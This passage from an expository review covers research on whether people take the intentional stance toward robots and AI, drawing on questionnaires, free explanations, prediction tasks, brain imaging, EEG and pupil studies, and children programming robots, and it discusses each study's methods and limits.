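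Clark Barrett and colleagues tested moral judgment in ten societies in 2016, using stories about people who did harm either on purpose or by accident. In one, a man takes somebody else's bag at a market, either to steal it or because he thinks it is his. People in Los Angeles judged the deliberate acts much more harshly than the accidents. Intentions affected judgments least on the Fijian island of Yasawa. Yasawans may still have noticed the intentions, since a person can understand that the man took the bag by mistake and still think that the owner's loss is what matters.

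A later study by Rita McNamara and colleagues (2019) supports this reading. Yasawans at first judged accidents more harshly than failed attempts to do harm. When the researchers prompted them to think about people's thoughts before judging, they judged the failed attempts more harshly. They could evidently reason about intentions, but gave them less weight unless something drew attention to them.

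## Experiments that show the same behavior in a person and in a machine

If people rarely explain a robot vacuum cleaner's behavior by beliefs and desires, the reason may be that it does much less than a neighbor does, and little that is puzzling, rather than that it is a machine. Researchers can separate these two reasons by describing the same behavior to everyone, and telling some people that a person did it and others that a machine did.

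### A person and a robot in the same kitchen

In their 2017 study, Thellman and colleagues gave 90 Swedish-speaking university students a questionnaire about a character called Ellis. Ellis was a woman in the photographs shown to 47 of the students and a humanoid robot in those shown to the other 43. Each page had one photograph and one sentence. In four pleasant scenes, Ellis mops the floor, makes a fantastic cake, gets a tip from the dinner guests, and is happy to be in the kitchen. In four unpleasant ones, Ellis lies about having cooked the dinner, burns the cake, breaks a glass, and is frustrated over cooking.

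On seven-point scales, the students rated how intentional, controllable and desirable each behavior was. They then rated how plausible each of seven types of cause was for that behavior. These types came from Böhm and Pfister's model and included conscious goals and dispositions.

On average, the students rated the robot's behavior as intentional as the woman's (4.16 and 4.14). They thought the robot had slightly less control over its behavior (4.08 against 4.61). This gap in control was widest for lying about the dinner and being happy, and the researchers could not explain why. The robot's clumsy-looking fingers do not seem to have mattered, since the gap was not similarly wide for breaking the glass.

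The ratings of causes were also similar, except for goals and dispositions. The table gives the average ratings for six of the eight behaviors.

| Behavior | Goal, woman | Goal, robot | Disposition, woman | Disposition, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mops the floor | 5.7 | 6.0 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Makes a fantastic cake | 6.4 | 5.8 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Is happy to be in the kitchen | 4.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
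| Lies about the dinner | 5.8 | 5.4 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Burns the cake | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Breaks a glass | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 2.6 |

The students rated dispositions as less plausible causes of the robot's behavior than of the person's in all eight scenes, and the difference was statistically significant in five. The Swedish word for "disposition" on the questionnaire can also mean "personality trait", so the students may only have been reluctant to say that a robot has a personality.

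A goal seemed to explain the fantastic cake better when the woman had made it but, strangely, seemed to explain the burned cake, the broken glass and the frustration better when Ellis was a robot. Ratings of intentionality probably followed the same pattern. The paper is inconsistent about the unpleasant behaviors, but judging by its averages, they seemed somewhat more intentional in the robot (about 3.3) than in the woman (about 2.9). Thellman and colleagues suggest that people see robots as more malevolent. Or people may expect machines to do what someone set them to do, so that even a broken glass looks less like an accident. Still, the students thought it unlikely that the robot had burned the cake on purpose.

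Thellman and colleagues conclude that the students took much the same intentional stance toward both agents. The two groups differed significantly in 12 of the 56 combinations of behavior and cause, with effect sizes from 0.48 to 0.68. (The paper counts 58 combinations, but eight behaviors times seven causes is 56.) About three of 56 comparisons would reach significance by chance. But with groups of this size, the study had only about a four-in-five chance of detecting a true effect of 0.6 and would usually miss one of 0.3, so the other 44 combinations may include some real differences.

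The students agreed with one another less about the robot than about the woman. The paper's measure of agreement about goals was 0.99 for the woman and 0.96 for the robot, which implies that the ratings of any two students would correlate at roughly 0.7 for the woman and 0.4 for the robot. The paper's two figures are close because they describe the average of more than forty people, which is very stable even when individuals disagree.

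A more basic limit is that all seven causes came from a model of how people explain people. A student who thought that the robot Ellis mopped the floor because somebody had programmed it to could not say so, and might well have given "conscious goal" a high rating as the closest option. The study is good evidence that people can apply the everyday categories to a robot in a fairly orderly way, but it does not show whether they would have chosen those categories themselves.

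### Explanations in people's own words

In *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences* (2019), Maartje de Graaf and Malle asked participants to explain in their own words what robots and people had done, then sorted the explanations with Malle's scheme. In an earlier study, they had looked for behaviors that people judge alike whether a person or a robot performs them, because if an act seemed deliberate in a person but accidental in a robot, the explanations would differ for that reason alone.

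In *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, Thellman and de Graaf describe the result as evidence that people spontaneously use the same kinds of explanation for robots as for people. People cite reasons, causal histories and mere causes for both, although not in quite the same proportions.

How much this result means depends on how one classifies the answer "because it was programmed to". De Graaf and Malle counted references to programming among the explanations of intentional behavior. In Malle's scheme, programming can be a causal history, like a person's upbringing or culture. The comparison is reasonable, since both shape what the agent now does. But someone who mentions a woman's upbringing normally assumes that she also had her own reasons for acting, while someone who mentions a robot's programming may think that the programming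 fully explains what it did.

Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *The Role of Agent's Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs*, classified such answers the other way. They asked 664 Americans to imagine driving through an unfamiliar part of a city, looking for parking. A stranger at the roadside calls out that there is a space, and in half of the stories also offers $10 to anyone who parks there. A picture showed the stranger as one of five robots or as a man. The participants decided whether to park there, then explained in their own words why the stranger had made the offer.

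The extra $10 makes the offer suspicious. When somebody is too generous for no clear reason, people imagine hidden motives or dangers, which the researchers call phantom costs. On a seven-point scale, suspicion averaged 3.1 without the money and 4.6 with it. People were also more suspicious of the man than of any of the robots.

Two coders classified explanations as mental if they cited what the stranger wanted, believed or intended, and as mechanistic if they cited programming, a malfunction, or the stranger doing its job. People gave mental explanations much more often for the man than for any of the robots. Only two people explained the man's offer mechanistically, but mechanistic explanations were common for the robots, especially when the offer was ordinary.

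People therefore explained the two kinds of agent differently when the story was the same and they could choose their own words. The coding accounts for only part of the difference. Moving "it was programmed to" into another category would reduce the number of mechanistic explanations for robots, but it would not add references to what the robot wanted.

People also gave more mental explanations for a robot's behavior when it offered $10 than when it merely pointed out the parking space. This is surprising, because hardly anyone suspects a motive when a vending machine drops two snacks instead of one. Lebrun and colleagues think people turn to the intentional stance when they might lose something. That fits Malle's observation that people look for reasons when behavior is surprising and matters to them. But an offer of money for parking is both risky and odd, and the experiment cannot show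 whether the risk or the oddness made the difference.

Some participants who saw a robot may have been describing the mind of a person they thought was operating it. The researchers asked them whether they had thought someone was controlling the robot remotely, and judging by the size of the later analysis, roughly one in five had. A participant who wrote that the robot "wants to lure me in" may have had a human thief in mind. The coders counted the mental states that people gave to the robot itself, but they could not always tell from a short answer whether the participant meant the robot or a person controlling it.

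### Predicting what a person, a robot or a computer will do

In all these studies, participants answered questions about behavior that had already happened. But Dennett introduced the intentional stance as a way to predict behavior, and people who readily explain a robot's action by its goals might still not expect the robot to pursue those goals.

Levin, Saylor and colleagues, in *Thinking About Thinking in Computers, Robots, and People*, tested this with six short scenarios. In one, an agent reaches twice for one of two objects, and then the objects change places. The question is whether the agent will next reach for the same object or for the same place, which now holds the other object. Someone who thinks the agent wanted the object should expect the agent to reach for that object again. Earlier research had found that babies expect this of a human hand but not of a mechanical claw.

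In another scenario, the agent has twice copied a person who threw a ball into a basket. On the third throw, the person misses. An agent that only copies movements will miss too, but one that understands the purpose will throw the ball into the basket. In other scenarios, the question was whether the agent would group objects by what they are (candy and office supplies) or by how they look.

Eleven people made predictions about a man called John, 12 about a robot called OSCAR with a head, arms and legs, and 10 about a computer vision system called SOCAR with a camera and a lifting device. They chose the goal-directed answer 59 percent of the time for John, 45 percent for the robot and 38 percent for the computer. Only the 21-point difference between John and the computer was statistically significant.

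The robot's average is misleading, because the robot did not fall between John and the computer in any of the six scenarios. Depending on the task, people expected it to be either more goal-directed than John or no more goal-directed than the computer. Levin and colleagues suspect that people have settled ideas about what computers do and what people do, but judge robots case by case. Each group had about a dozen people, so some of this variation may be noise.

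The scenarios also differed slightly, because the researchers used more passive, mechanical language for the computer than for John and the robot. Saying that a machine "repeats" an action already suggests that it copies the movement, while "imitates" more easily allows for understanding the action's purpose. Some of the gap between John and the computer may therefore come from the wording.

Another experiment by Levin and colleagues avoids this problem by using invented facts. They told 23 students that a Dell computer, or the brain of a man named John, had some unfamiliar feature, and asked what else would have it. Some features involved understanding other minds, such as a special rule for working out what information another person wants. Others involved only storing or transmitting information. When the students learned that John had a feature for storing or transmitting information,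 they thought a computer would have it too in 64 percent of cases, compared with 39 percent for features that involved understanding minds. So how alike they considered people and computers depended on the kind of feature.

When the students learned about the Dell first, the distinction disappeared, and they extended both kinds of feature to people about equally often (42 and 45 percent). Perhaps a rule for predicting what people want sounds like ordinary data processing once students have heard that a Dell uses it.

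Killingsworth, Saylor and Levin (2011) asked participants to divide actions into units as either a person or a machine would. For a person, participants marked fewer, larger units, with breaks where the actor's goal changed. For a machine, they marked smaller units that followed the actor's movements. They seemed to expect a person to see actions in terms of goals, such as making tea, and a machine to see movements, such as an arm going up and down.

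*Mental State Attribution to Robots* (Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke, 2022) reviewed 155 studies and found the same ranking as the prediction experiment. People tend to attribute mental states least to computers, more to robots and most to other people. How far this order holds seems to depend on whether the machine behaves socially. The studies measured attribution in many different ways, and what people report sometimes conflicts with how their bodies and brains respond, so the ranking is more reliable than any estimate of how large the differences are.

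### Choosing between a mental and a mechanical caption

One way to test how people explain a robot's behavior is to offer them both a mental and a mechanical explanation. *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues, 2019) introduces a questionnaire called InStance that does this. Each of its 34 items has three photographs that tell a small story about iCub, a humanoid robot, doing things such as grasping, pointing, looking at something or turning its head. Below the photographs are two captions with a slider between them. One caption explains what iCub does by a mental state, such as curiosity or a desire, and the other by something mechanical, such as calibration or a malfunction.

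People move a slider toward the caption they find more plausible. The slider starts at 50, on a scale from 0 (fully mechanical) to 100 (fully mental). Over all 34 items, 106 Italian speakers averaged 41, slightly on the mechanical side. The highest average was 78, for an item where iCub is with one other person, and the lowest was 10, for one where iCub is alone.

An average near the middle usually means that people disagreed, rather than that they were undecided. One item averaged almost exactly 50, but its standard deviation was 42, out of a possible maximum of about 50 on this scale. Most people must have moved the slider far toward one end, with about equal numbers choosing each. Among the 89 people with no experience of robots, 62 leaned toward mechanical captions overall and 27 toward mental ones. Age, sex, education and scores on two tests of mindreading did not predict which way people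 leaned.

Marchesi and colleagues conclude that people sometimes take the intentional stance toward a robot. They support this by showing that the average score differs significantly from zero, but almost any result would pass that test, since one person moving the slider slightly toward a mental caption would raise the average above zero. The nine items out of 34 that averaged above 50 are better evidence.

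In eight of those nine, iCub is with one other person. Items that show it with one person average 54, compared with 35 for items that show it alone. The researchers found no difference between social and solitary scenes, but they tested whether people who gave mental answers to one social item also gave them to the others. Company could raise everyone's scores without producing that pattern. Still, company alone is not enough, because the two items that show iCub with two people averaged only 33 and 24. What the robot seems to be doing with the other person probably matters more than whether someone is there.

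The forced choice is the most disputed feature of the questionnaire. It assumes that the more somebody accepts one caption, the less they accept the other. But somebody may accept both, as the owner of Datteri's robotic vacuum cleaner can. In InStance, such a person can only choose the middle of the slider, which also means "I have no idea". The score is also relative, so if iCub is looking at another player's cards and the mechanical caption is far-fetched, people may choose the mental one without finding it very convincing.

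Good mechanical captions were hard to write. Before the study, 14 people with philosophy degrees read the captions without the photographs and rated them from 0 (totally mechanistic) to 10 (totally mentalistic). The mental captions averaged 8.2, but the mechanical ones averaged 4.3, close to the middle. The researchers rewrote 15 captions, nearly all of them mechanical.

The questionnaire also cannot show how iCub compares with a person. Marchesi and colleagues tried a version in which a person posed for the photographs, but participants found the task very strange and thought the person looked robotic and unnatural, partly because the actor had to keep iCub's stiff posture and blank face. Both kinds of caption make sense for iCub, but the mechanical ones, such as those about motor calibration, make no sense for a person. For that reason alone, everyone would presumably score near 100 for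 a person.

### Robots that look more or less human

If people attribute minds to machines because they resemble people, they should attribute a mind more readily to a robot with a human face than to one that looks like an appliance. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) tested this with pictures of three household robots. Toyota's Human Support Robot has one arm and a gripper, and scores about 10 out of 100 in a database that rates robots on how human they look. Nao, a small plastic humanoid, scores 46. Nadine, which has skin, hair and a woman's face, scores 97.

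Sixty people in Britain saw each robot. They read about ten household actions, such as separating light and dark laundry, and wrote the explanation they would expect the robot to give for each. Of the 600 explanations for each robot, 64 percent were mental for the Toyota robot, 72 percent for Nao and 74 percent for Nadine. The correlation between how human the robot looked and how many mental explanations a person gave was real but weak, at 0.18. Almost all of the increase came between the Toyota robot and Nao, with very little added for Nadine, which looks nearly human.

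Lebrun and colleagues expected people to give more mental explanations for robots that looked more human, but found no difference. The robots ranged from a desktop device called Jibo to a near-copy of the Japanese roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro. Even the copy received far fewer mental explanations than Ishiguro himself, the man in the sixth picture, so looking human seems to affect how people explain behavior much less than being human does. The copy aroused more suspicion than the other robots, perhaps because people also found it creepy.

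Even the Toyota robot received mental explanations nearly two thirds of the time, while Lebrun's robots attracted many mechanistic ones. Much of this difference probably comes from the coding. Kopecka and Such counted "The fridge was empty" as a mental explanation, reasoning that the robot must have perceived the fridge. They also counted "To keep the plant healthy" as mental, because it states a desire. Malle codes such answers about people the same way. But by this rule, "the room was cold" would be a mental explanation of why a thermostat turned on the heat. An answer like "The fridge was empty" does not show whether the writer had a perceiving robot in mind or only a sensor.

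Some people made it clear that they meant a sensor. Kopecka and Such coded answers such as "its sensors were triggered" as non-mental, and these were most common for the Toyota robot. The less human the robot looked, the more likely people were to say that the user had asked for something. References to programming were equally common for all three robots, even Nadine, with her humanlike face.

The mental explanations mostly cited what the robot perceived, knew or wanted. Only four of the 1,800 answers mentioned a feeling, and only two mentioned a choice between alternatives. In Malle's studies of how people explain each other's behavior, a similar share of explanations, two thirds, cited reasons or other mental states. But people commonly say that somebody acted from anger or worry, and almost nobody expected a robot to give such an explanation. The choice of household chores as tasks may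 account for part of this difference, since most people don't sort laundry out of strong feeling either.

People sometimes attribute quite complicated thoughts to robots. Thellman and de Graaf describe an online experiment in which 155 people watched a video based on the same idea as the test with Maxi's chocolate. In the video, a man or woman distracts a robot called Pepper and moves a ball from under a blue cup to under a red one. Nineteen percent of the viewers explained what Pepper did next by its belief that the person was trying to deceive it. The researchers say robots of this kind do not form beliefs about other people's intentions. Those viewers were also less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a later negotiation. The experiment had no version with a human in Pepper's place, so it doesn't show whether viewers would explain a person's behavior this way more or less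 often.

### Robots that people only imagine

Most participants in these experiments had little or no experience with robots. In Marchesi's study, 84 percent said they were completely unfamiliar with robots, and in Lebrun's, 43 percent reported no experience with them at all. Participants judged a machine from one or a few photographs and a sentence or two, and had to imagine the rest.

The stories often described the robot as if it already had a mind. In them, a robot could bake a fantastic cake, lie about dinner and be happy in a kitchen, which no robot on sale in 2017 could do. A student who accepts this for the sake of the questionnaire has accepted a fictional character, much as a viewer accepts that Donald Duck is angry, so whether Ellis had a goal is partly a question about the story. Kopecka and Such introduced their robots as autonomous and asked what each would say about its own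 actions, which also assumes a good deal about the robots. Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026) found in *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?* that people differ on whether a robot's mental states are real, so identical ratings may not express the same view.

The wording of the question matters too, as it does when people explain one another. Kopecka and Such first asked how the robot should explain its action, but some people in a small trial gave answers like "Try this cafe" instead of explanations. Changing the question to "Why did the robot do it?" solved that problem, but people also ask about a person's reasons this way. An engineer asking about a fault would more likely say "What made it do that?", and nobody has reported whether that wording would lower the figures.

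Pictures may also misrepresent how people respond to each other. In an earlier experiment by Lebrun and colleagues, a person or a Nao robot offered people a cookie, sometimes with $2 added. People accepted the offer more often from a person who was physically present than from one on a screen, but physical presence made no significant difference for the robot. If this holds more widely, photographs show how people respond to robots reasonably well but how they respond to each other less well, and experiments that rely on photographs could understate the difference between the two.

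## Brain and eye measurements of how people treat machines

Someone who says that a robot is curious may only be playing along, or giving the answer the researchers seem to want. Some researchers therefore measure responses that people do not choose. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen as a rough sign of which parts of the brain are more active. An older method, positron emission tomography (PET), uses a radioactive tracer for much the same purpose. Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages on the scalp. It locates brain activity only vaguely but can time it to within a few thousandths of a second. Cameras can also record the pupils, which widen slightly during mental effort.

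Researchers often use short stories to find the brain regions that respond when people think about minds. In Abu-Akel, Apperly and colleagues' *Re-imaging the intentional stance* (2020), half of the stories are about somebody with a false belief, as in the test with Maxi's chocolate, and half are about something like an out-of-date photograph. Both kinds require readers to keep track of something that misrepresents the facts, but only the first involves a mind. Several regions respond more to the stories about beliefs, mainly the temporoparietal junction, above and behind each ear, and the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead. Another is the precuneus, on the inner surface of the brain toward the back. Neuroscientists call thinking about other minds "mentalizing", and these are the mentalizing regions.

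### Games against people and machines

If people think about a machine's mind while playing against it, these regions should respond much as they do when the opponent is a person. Gallagher, Jack and colleagues (2002), in *Imaging the Intentional Stance in a Competitive Game*, scanned volunteers with PET while they played rock, paper, scissors. The volunteers believed they were playing either a person or a computer that followed simple rules. Only a part of the medial prefrontal cortex responded more when they believed they were playing a person.

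In *Can Machines Think?* (2008), Krach, Hegel and colleagues added robots. Twenty men played a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate. Each got 20 points if both cooperated and nothing if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player got 10 points and the other got 20. A player could therefore beat the opponent by refusing to cooperate, but never earned more points that way than by cooperating. The researchers told the men both to win and to score high, which gave the men a reason to guess what the opponent would do.

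The opponents were a computer, a pair of Lego arms that pressed buttons, a robot called BARTHOC Jr. with a childlike face and moving eyes, and a man. The players did not know that all four made random moves. Activity in the right temporoparietal junction and the medial prefrontal cortex rose in that order, from the computer to the man. The players also had more fun with the more human-looking opponents and thought they were more intelligent. Some talked to BARTHOC Jr. or insulted it, and after the scan some waved to it.

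Chaminade, Rosset and colleagues (2012), in *How do we think machines think?*, analyzed brain scans of 18 men playing rock, paper, scissors against an experimenter, a small humanoid robot and a computer that chose at random. They told the men that the robot ran a program that learned from earlier rounds and tried to win. The medial prefrontal cortex and right temporoparietal junction responded more to the experimenter than to either machine, and did not respond significantly more to the robot than to the computer. Regions involved in attention, working memory and planning movements responded most to the experimenter, less to the robot and least to the computer.

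The studies may disagree partly because they used different comparisons. Krach and colleagues compared each opponent with pressing two buttons in turn, and even the computer produced more activity around the right temporoparietal junction than the button pressing did. Chaminade and colleagues compared the robot with another opponent, which makes a difference harder to detect. Another possible reason is that BARTHOC Jr. had an expressive face. And in a group of 18, somewhat more activity for a robot than for a random computer might not reach statistical significance.

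A larger study does not clearly support the gradual rise either. Jastrzab, Chaudhury and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond human-likeness*, had 42 men play rock, paper, scissors against a woman, a humanoid robot, a machine-like robot with a forklift and expressive pixelated eyes, and a computer algorithm that supposedly chose at random. Several mentalizing regions responded most to the woman. Activity in these regions during the games did not differ significantly between the two robots, or between either robot and the computer. The woman produced significantly more activity in the right temporoparietal junction than either robot did, but not significantly more than the computer. Excluding the six men who doubted that the videos of their opponents were live did not change the results.

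Jastrzab and colleagues nevertheless report that activity increased with how human the opponent looked. They tested whether responses rise across the four opponents in a given order. This test would be positive even if the three machines produced equal responses and only the woman produced a larger one, so it cannot show that the robots fall in between. Krach and colleagues used a similar test, but they also looked for the curved pattern that such a gap would create and did not find it. Their evidence for a gradual rise is therefore better, although it comes from only 20 men.

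When Jastrzab and colleagues swapped the order of the two robots, the trend became slightly stronger. The men had rated the machine-like robot as more fun and more competitive than the humanoid. In one video, the machine-like robot lost, pouted, slammed its forklift on the table and drove around in circles. The researchers suggest that seeming sociable may matter at least as much as looking human. They present this as a hypothesis for later work, and it remains one because the two robots did not differ significantly when compared directly.

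Abu-Akel and colleagues point out that in most of these games the human opponent is trying to win, while the computer follows a rule or chooses at random, so the opponents differ in how they play as well as in whether they are human. To separate these differences, the researchers told 24 students that they would play against a professional player, a person following a script, an artificial intelligence program that analyzed their strategy, and a program following a script. All the opponents' moves were in fact random.

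Opponents who supposedly chose their own moves produced more activity than those following a script in the temporoparietal junction on both sides, the medial prefrontal cortex and the precuneus. Activity differed between human and computer opponents only in the right temporoparietal junction and the medial prefrontal cortex. Abu-Akel and colleagues conclude that people mentalize about whatever they believe is thinking, as Dennett's account predicts. However, their main comparison averages over human and computer opponents. The evidence that the effect holds for computers is that it was not significantly larger for human opponents in these regions, which is weak evidence in a group of 24. The conclusion also conflicts with Chaminade's result, because the robot in that study was supposedly working out a strategy too.

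None of these players talked with their opponents during the scans. In an experiment described in *Going Beyond the "Synthetic Method"* (2022), people in a scanner talked with either a person or a robotic head that the same person secretly controlled. Jastrzab and colleagues report that the temporoparietal junction responded more in the conversations with a person, but the medial prefrontal cortex did not. The experiment thus reproduced only part of the pattern from the games.

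### From an active region to an attributed mind

Saxe, Carey and Kanwisher (2004) note in *Understanding other minds* that many people have wondered whether brain imaging has ever constrained a theory of how people think. Experiments using stories about false beliefs show that a region becomes active when people think about minds. The difficulty is that researchers studying robots must infer the reverse, that people are thinking about a mind because the region is active.

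Suppose *M* means that a player is thinking about the opponent's mind and *A* that the region is active. By Bayes' theorem,

P(*M* | *A*) = P(*A* | *M*) P(*M*) / [P(*A* | *M*) P(*M*) + P(*A* | not *M*) P(not *M*)].

In an invented example, the region is active 80 percent of the time when people think about minds and 40 percent of the time when they do not. If we initially thought there was a 50 percent chance that the player was thinking about the robot's mind, seeing the activity should raise our estimate to 67 percent. If we started at 20 percent, it should rise only to 33 percent. The example shows that the inference depends heavily on how often the region is active for other reasons.

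The temporoparietal junction and the precuneus respond when people think about others' minds, but the first also responds when people shift their attention, and the second when they remember things or form mental images. Wykowska (2020), in *Social Robots to Test Flexibility of Human Social Cognition*, reviews experiments in which a face on a screen looks to one side before a target appears. People's attention followed the gaze more strongly when they believed that a person, rather than a program, controlled the eyes, and activity in the temporoparietal junction differed in the same way. This could mean that they were thinking about the person's mind, or only that they were paying more attention.

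The games have the same problem, because people enjoy playing against other people. Chaminade and colleagues found that even the attention regions responded more to the experimenter than to the robot, and suggest that the men were more involved when they played against the experimenter. Abu-Akel and colleagues partly address this problem by showing that active opponents and stories about false beliefs activated overlapping brain areas in the same students. This makes mentalizing a more likely explanation than it would be if the researchers had relied only on what earlier studies had linked a region to. But someone working out an active opponent's strategy also has more to remember and attend to.

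More activity does not always go with more mentalizing, either. Ge and Han (2008), in *Distinct Neurocognitive Strategies for Comprehensions of Human and Artificial Intelligence*, scanned people while they worked out how a person or a computer had reasoned. When the reasoner was a person, activity rose in the precuneus but fell in the lower part of the medial prefrontal cortex. In Jastrzab's study, the mentalizing regions were no more active during the games than during rest, even when the opponent was the woman. The researchers suggest that people resting in a scanner may already be thinking about other people. "Active" always means more active than during some other task, so the choice of that task can change the result.

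Even if brain scans showed that a player was mentalizing, they would not show whether he believed his opponent had a mind. Someone may think about a chess program's "plans" in the same way as a person's and still be sure that the program has no mind. The scans are therefore evidence of how people work out what a machine will do, but only indirect evidence of whether they believe it has a mind. They also would not show whether the player was applying a theory of minds or imagining himself in the opponent's place.

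### People who favor mental or mechanical explanations

Other researchers have looked for physical differences between people who explain the same robot differently. Bossi and colleagues (2020) recorded EEG while people rested, then gave them the InStance questionnaire, which offers mental and mechanical captions for pictures of the robot iCub. Marchesi, Bossi and colleagues (2021) report in *I Am Looking for Your Mind* that beta activity in these recordings, a rhythm of roughly 13 to 30 cycles per second, distinguished people who favored mental captions from those who favored mechanical ones. Because the recordings were made before the questionnaire, they cannot show people attributing a mind to iCub, but they suggest that people's choices partly reflect differences that already existed.

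Marchesi and colleagues measured pupils while people answered the questionnaire. They first had people watch the robot iCub pretend to play solitaire on a laptop and occasionally turn toward a second screen. The robot reproduced the varied head and eye movements of a real person in one session and repeated a single pattern in the other. After each session, people heard pairs of captions through headphones and chose between them.

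Average scores were almost the same after the two sessions, about 43 and 44 out of 100. In a separate analysis of individual choices, people chose mental captions somewhat more often after watching the humanlike movements. The main pupil analysis covered 21 of the 34 people with usable data. Of these 21, 12 had clearly favored mental captions and 9 had clearly favored mechanical ones. Among those who favored mechanical captions, people's pupils widened more when the caption they chose matched the behavior they had just watched. Among those who favored mental captions, pupils tended to widen more with mental captions whatever the robot had done, but this result was not statistically significant.

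The researchers had expected people to make more effort when a robot's behavior conflicted with their usual way of explaining it. The mechanical group's results do not fit this expectation very well, because their pupils also widened when they gave a mechanical explanation of mechanical behavior. Marchesi and colleagues suggest that these people made an effort to take the robot's behavior into account. They may have, but pupils also widen with interest or excitement, and with only nine people in the group, we can't tell which was the cause.

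### Irony from a person or from an AI

Irony offers another way to study the question, because an ironic remark makes sense only if the speaker meant something other than the literal words. *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (Rao, Wu and Cai, 2025) used short written dialogues in Chinese. In one, somebody says that they ate fried chicken all day, and the reply is "You eat so healthily!" In the literal version, the first speaker had eaten salad. The researchers told 30 participants that the replies came from another person and told 29 others that the same replies came from an AI companion.

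Participants read each reply word by word while the researchers recorded EEG. They later reread the dialogues and labelled each reply that did not match the statement before it as ironic, a misunderstanding, polite or something else. In the table of main results, the percentages are shares of the 40 mismatched replies that each participant read, and the voltages are the average difference between the responses to ironic and literal replies.

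| | Reply from a person | Reply from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Read as irony | 842 (70%) | 634 (55%) |
| Read as a misunderstanding | 177 (15%) | 455 (39%) |
| Read as politeness | 102 (9%) | 40 (3%) |
| Early brain response (150–300 milliseconds) | 0.50 microvolts | 0.21 microvolts |
| Late brain response (450–900 milliseconds) | 0.62 microvolts | 0.35 microvolts |

People most often read the AI's mismatched replies as ironic, but they read them as misunderstandings more than twice as often as they did a person's. When they read a reply as ironic, they were about equally likely to call it sarcastic or humorous in both groups. Rao and colleagues conclude that people take a partial intentional stance toward the AI.

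The researchers regard a misunderstanding as closer to a mechanistic explanation, but a person who misunderstands a remark has formed a false belief, which is a mental state. The choices therefore show that people less often thought the AI had intended the mismatch, not that they attributed fewer mental states to it. The researchers also mention that participants may have found some scripted replies unnatural but been reluctant to say that a person had misunderstood.

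Researchers associate the early brain response with noticing that something does not fit, and the late one with working out what the speaker meant. Both were smaller for the AI, while a response between them, associated with surprise, did not differ significantly. The smaller late response may mean that people put less effort into finding an intention behind the AI's words. But the average also includes replies that people took to be errors, and there were more of these for the AI. If such replies produce less of the late response, that alone would make the AI's average smaller.

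The statistics also make the difference in brain responses look more certain than it is. The analysis used more than 260,000 readings from individual electrodes and allowed for differences between participants in overall voltage, but not in how strongly each responded to irony. With about 30 people in each of the two groups, a few unusually strong responders could have a large effect on the comparison. The difference in how people classified the replies is better established.

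Participants who considered AI more sincere or trustworthy had smaller late responses to its irony. Rao and colleagues take this to mean that these participants understood the irony more easily. But when they compare the AI with a person, they take a smaller response to mean that people were less inclined to look for an intention. Both interpretations may be right, but we can't tell which applies from the size of the response alone.

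In earlier work, Rao and colleagues found that the direction of the difference depends on the kind of mistake. When people thought a language model had written the text, a response associated with nonsensical meanings was smaller, but a response associated with grammatical errors was larger. Perhaps readers expect a language model to get facts wrong but not grammar. If so, some of these differences reflect what people think AI is good at, and not necessarily any view about its mind.

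Rao and colleagues also describe an fMRI study in which people's ratings did not distinguish a chatbot's language from a person's, but a computer program could identify which of the two they had encountered from activity in their mentalizing regions. They infer that people registered the difference without being aware of it. However, the program may have relied on brain responses to some difference in the language that had nothing to do with whether the readers thought a mind had produced it.

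### When answers and actions come apart

What people say about a robot can also differ from how they act toward it. Thellman, Koenders and colleagues (2024) report this in *Does the Robot Know It Is Being Distracted?*, based on the experiment in which a person distracts a robot while moving a ball between cups. Some viewers predicted that the robot would still find the ball. The researchers took this as a sign that these viewers implicitly credited the robot with knowing that the person meant to distract it, but the viewers might instead have thought that its cameras could see everything.

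The viewers who made this prediction later played differently from the other viewers against a virtual version of the robot. But when Thellman and colleagues asked directly about the robot's ability to reason about other people's intentions, the two groups gave similar answers. Seeing the robot find the ball changed what people said about its reasoning but not how they played. If the researchers had used only the questionnaire or only the game, they would have missed one of these effects.

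## Experiments that change what people know about a machine

Someone who has programmed a robot vacuum cleaner built part of what makes it act, knows the rules it follows, can usually predict what it will do next, and has probably noticed how little it resembles her. Any of these could make her less inclined than a neighbor who only watches it to say that it wants to recharge. In ordinary life they tend to occur together, so comparing programmers with other people cannot show which one matters. Experiments can help separate them by changing what people know or do while keeping the machine the same.

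### Children who program a robot

Levy and Mioduser (2007), in *Does it "want" or "was it programmed to..."?*, gave six Israeli kindergarten children, aged five and six, a Lego robot that could sense light and touch. The children programmed it by dragging pictures on a screen, for example to make it back away when its sensor detected a flashlight. In five sessions about a week apart, they programmed the robot and also explained what it did in demonstrations. The researchers divided the children's descriptions of the demonstrations into 341 utterances and coded each as psychological ("He's trying to pass between the barriers"), technological ("He sensed the light") or a combination of the two.

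In the easiest demonstration, the robot followed a flashlight out of a cave. A single rule is enough to explain this (if there is light, go forward), and three of the five children whose answers were recorded gave purely technological explanations. In the next demonstration, the robot circled the edge of a white page lying on a dark rug. Its program had two rules (on white, go forward; on dark, turn). This time all five children used psychological language, and three used nothing else. A girl called Naomi said that the robot did not want to see the rug and did not understand what the white was.

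Levy and Mioduser think the children knew that the robot was a machine but could keep track of only one condition and one action without help. Stating a goal is shorter than listing rules. For example, "it wants to go on the blocks", said about a robot on a checkerboard, sums up several rules. This is close to Dennett's idea that beliefs and desires give a shorter description of behavior, although these children would have needed only a few rules to describe the robot's behavior instead.

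In the last two demonstrations, which involved even more rules, some children returned to purely technological explanations. The researchers connect this with the children's growing experience of programming, but their evidence is only four explanations by three children. Two of these came from a child whose earlier explanations were lost in a recording failure. Another of the three went back to a psychological explanation in the hardest task.

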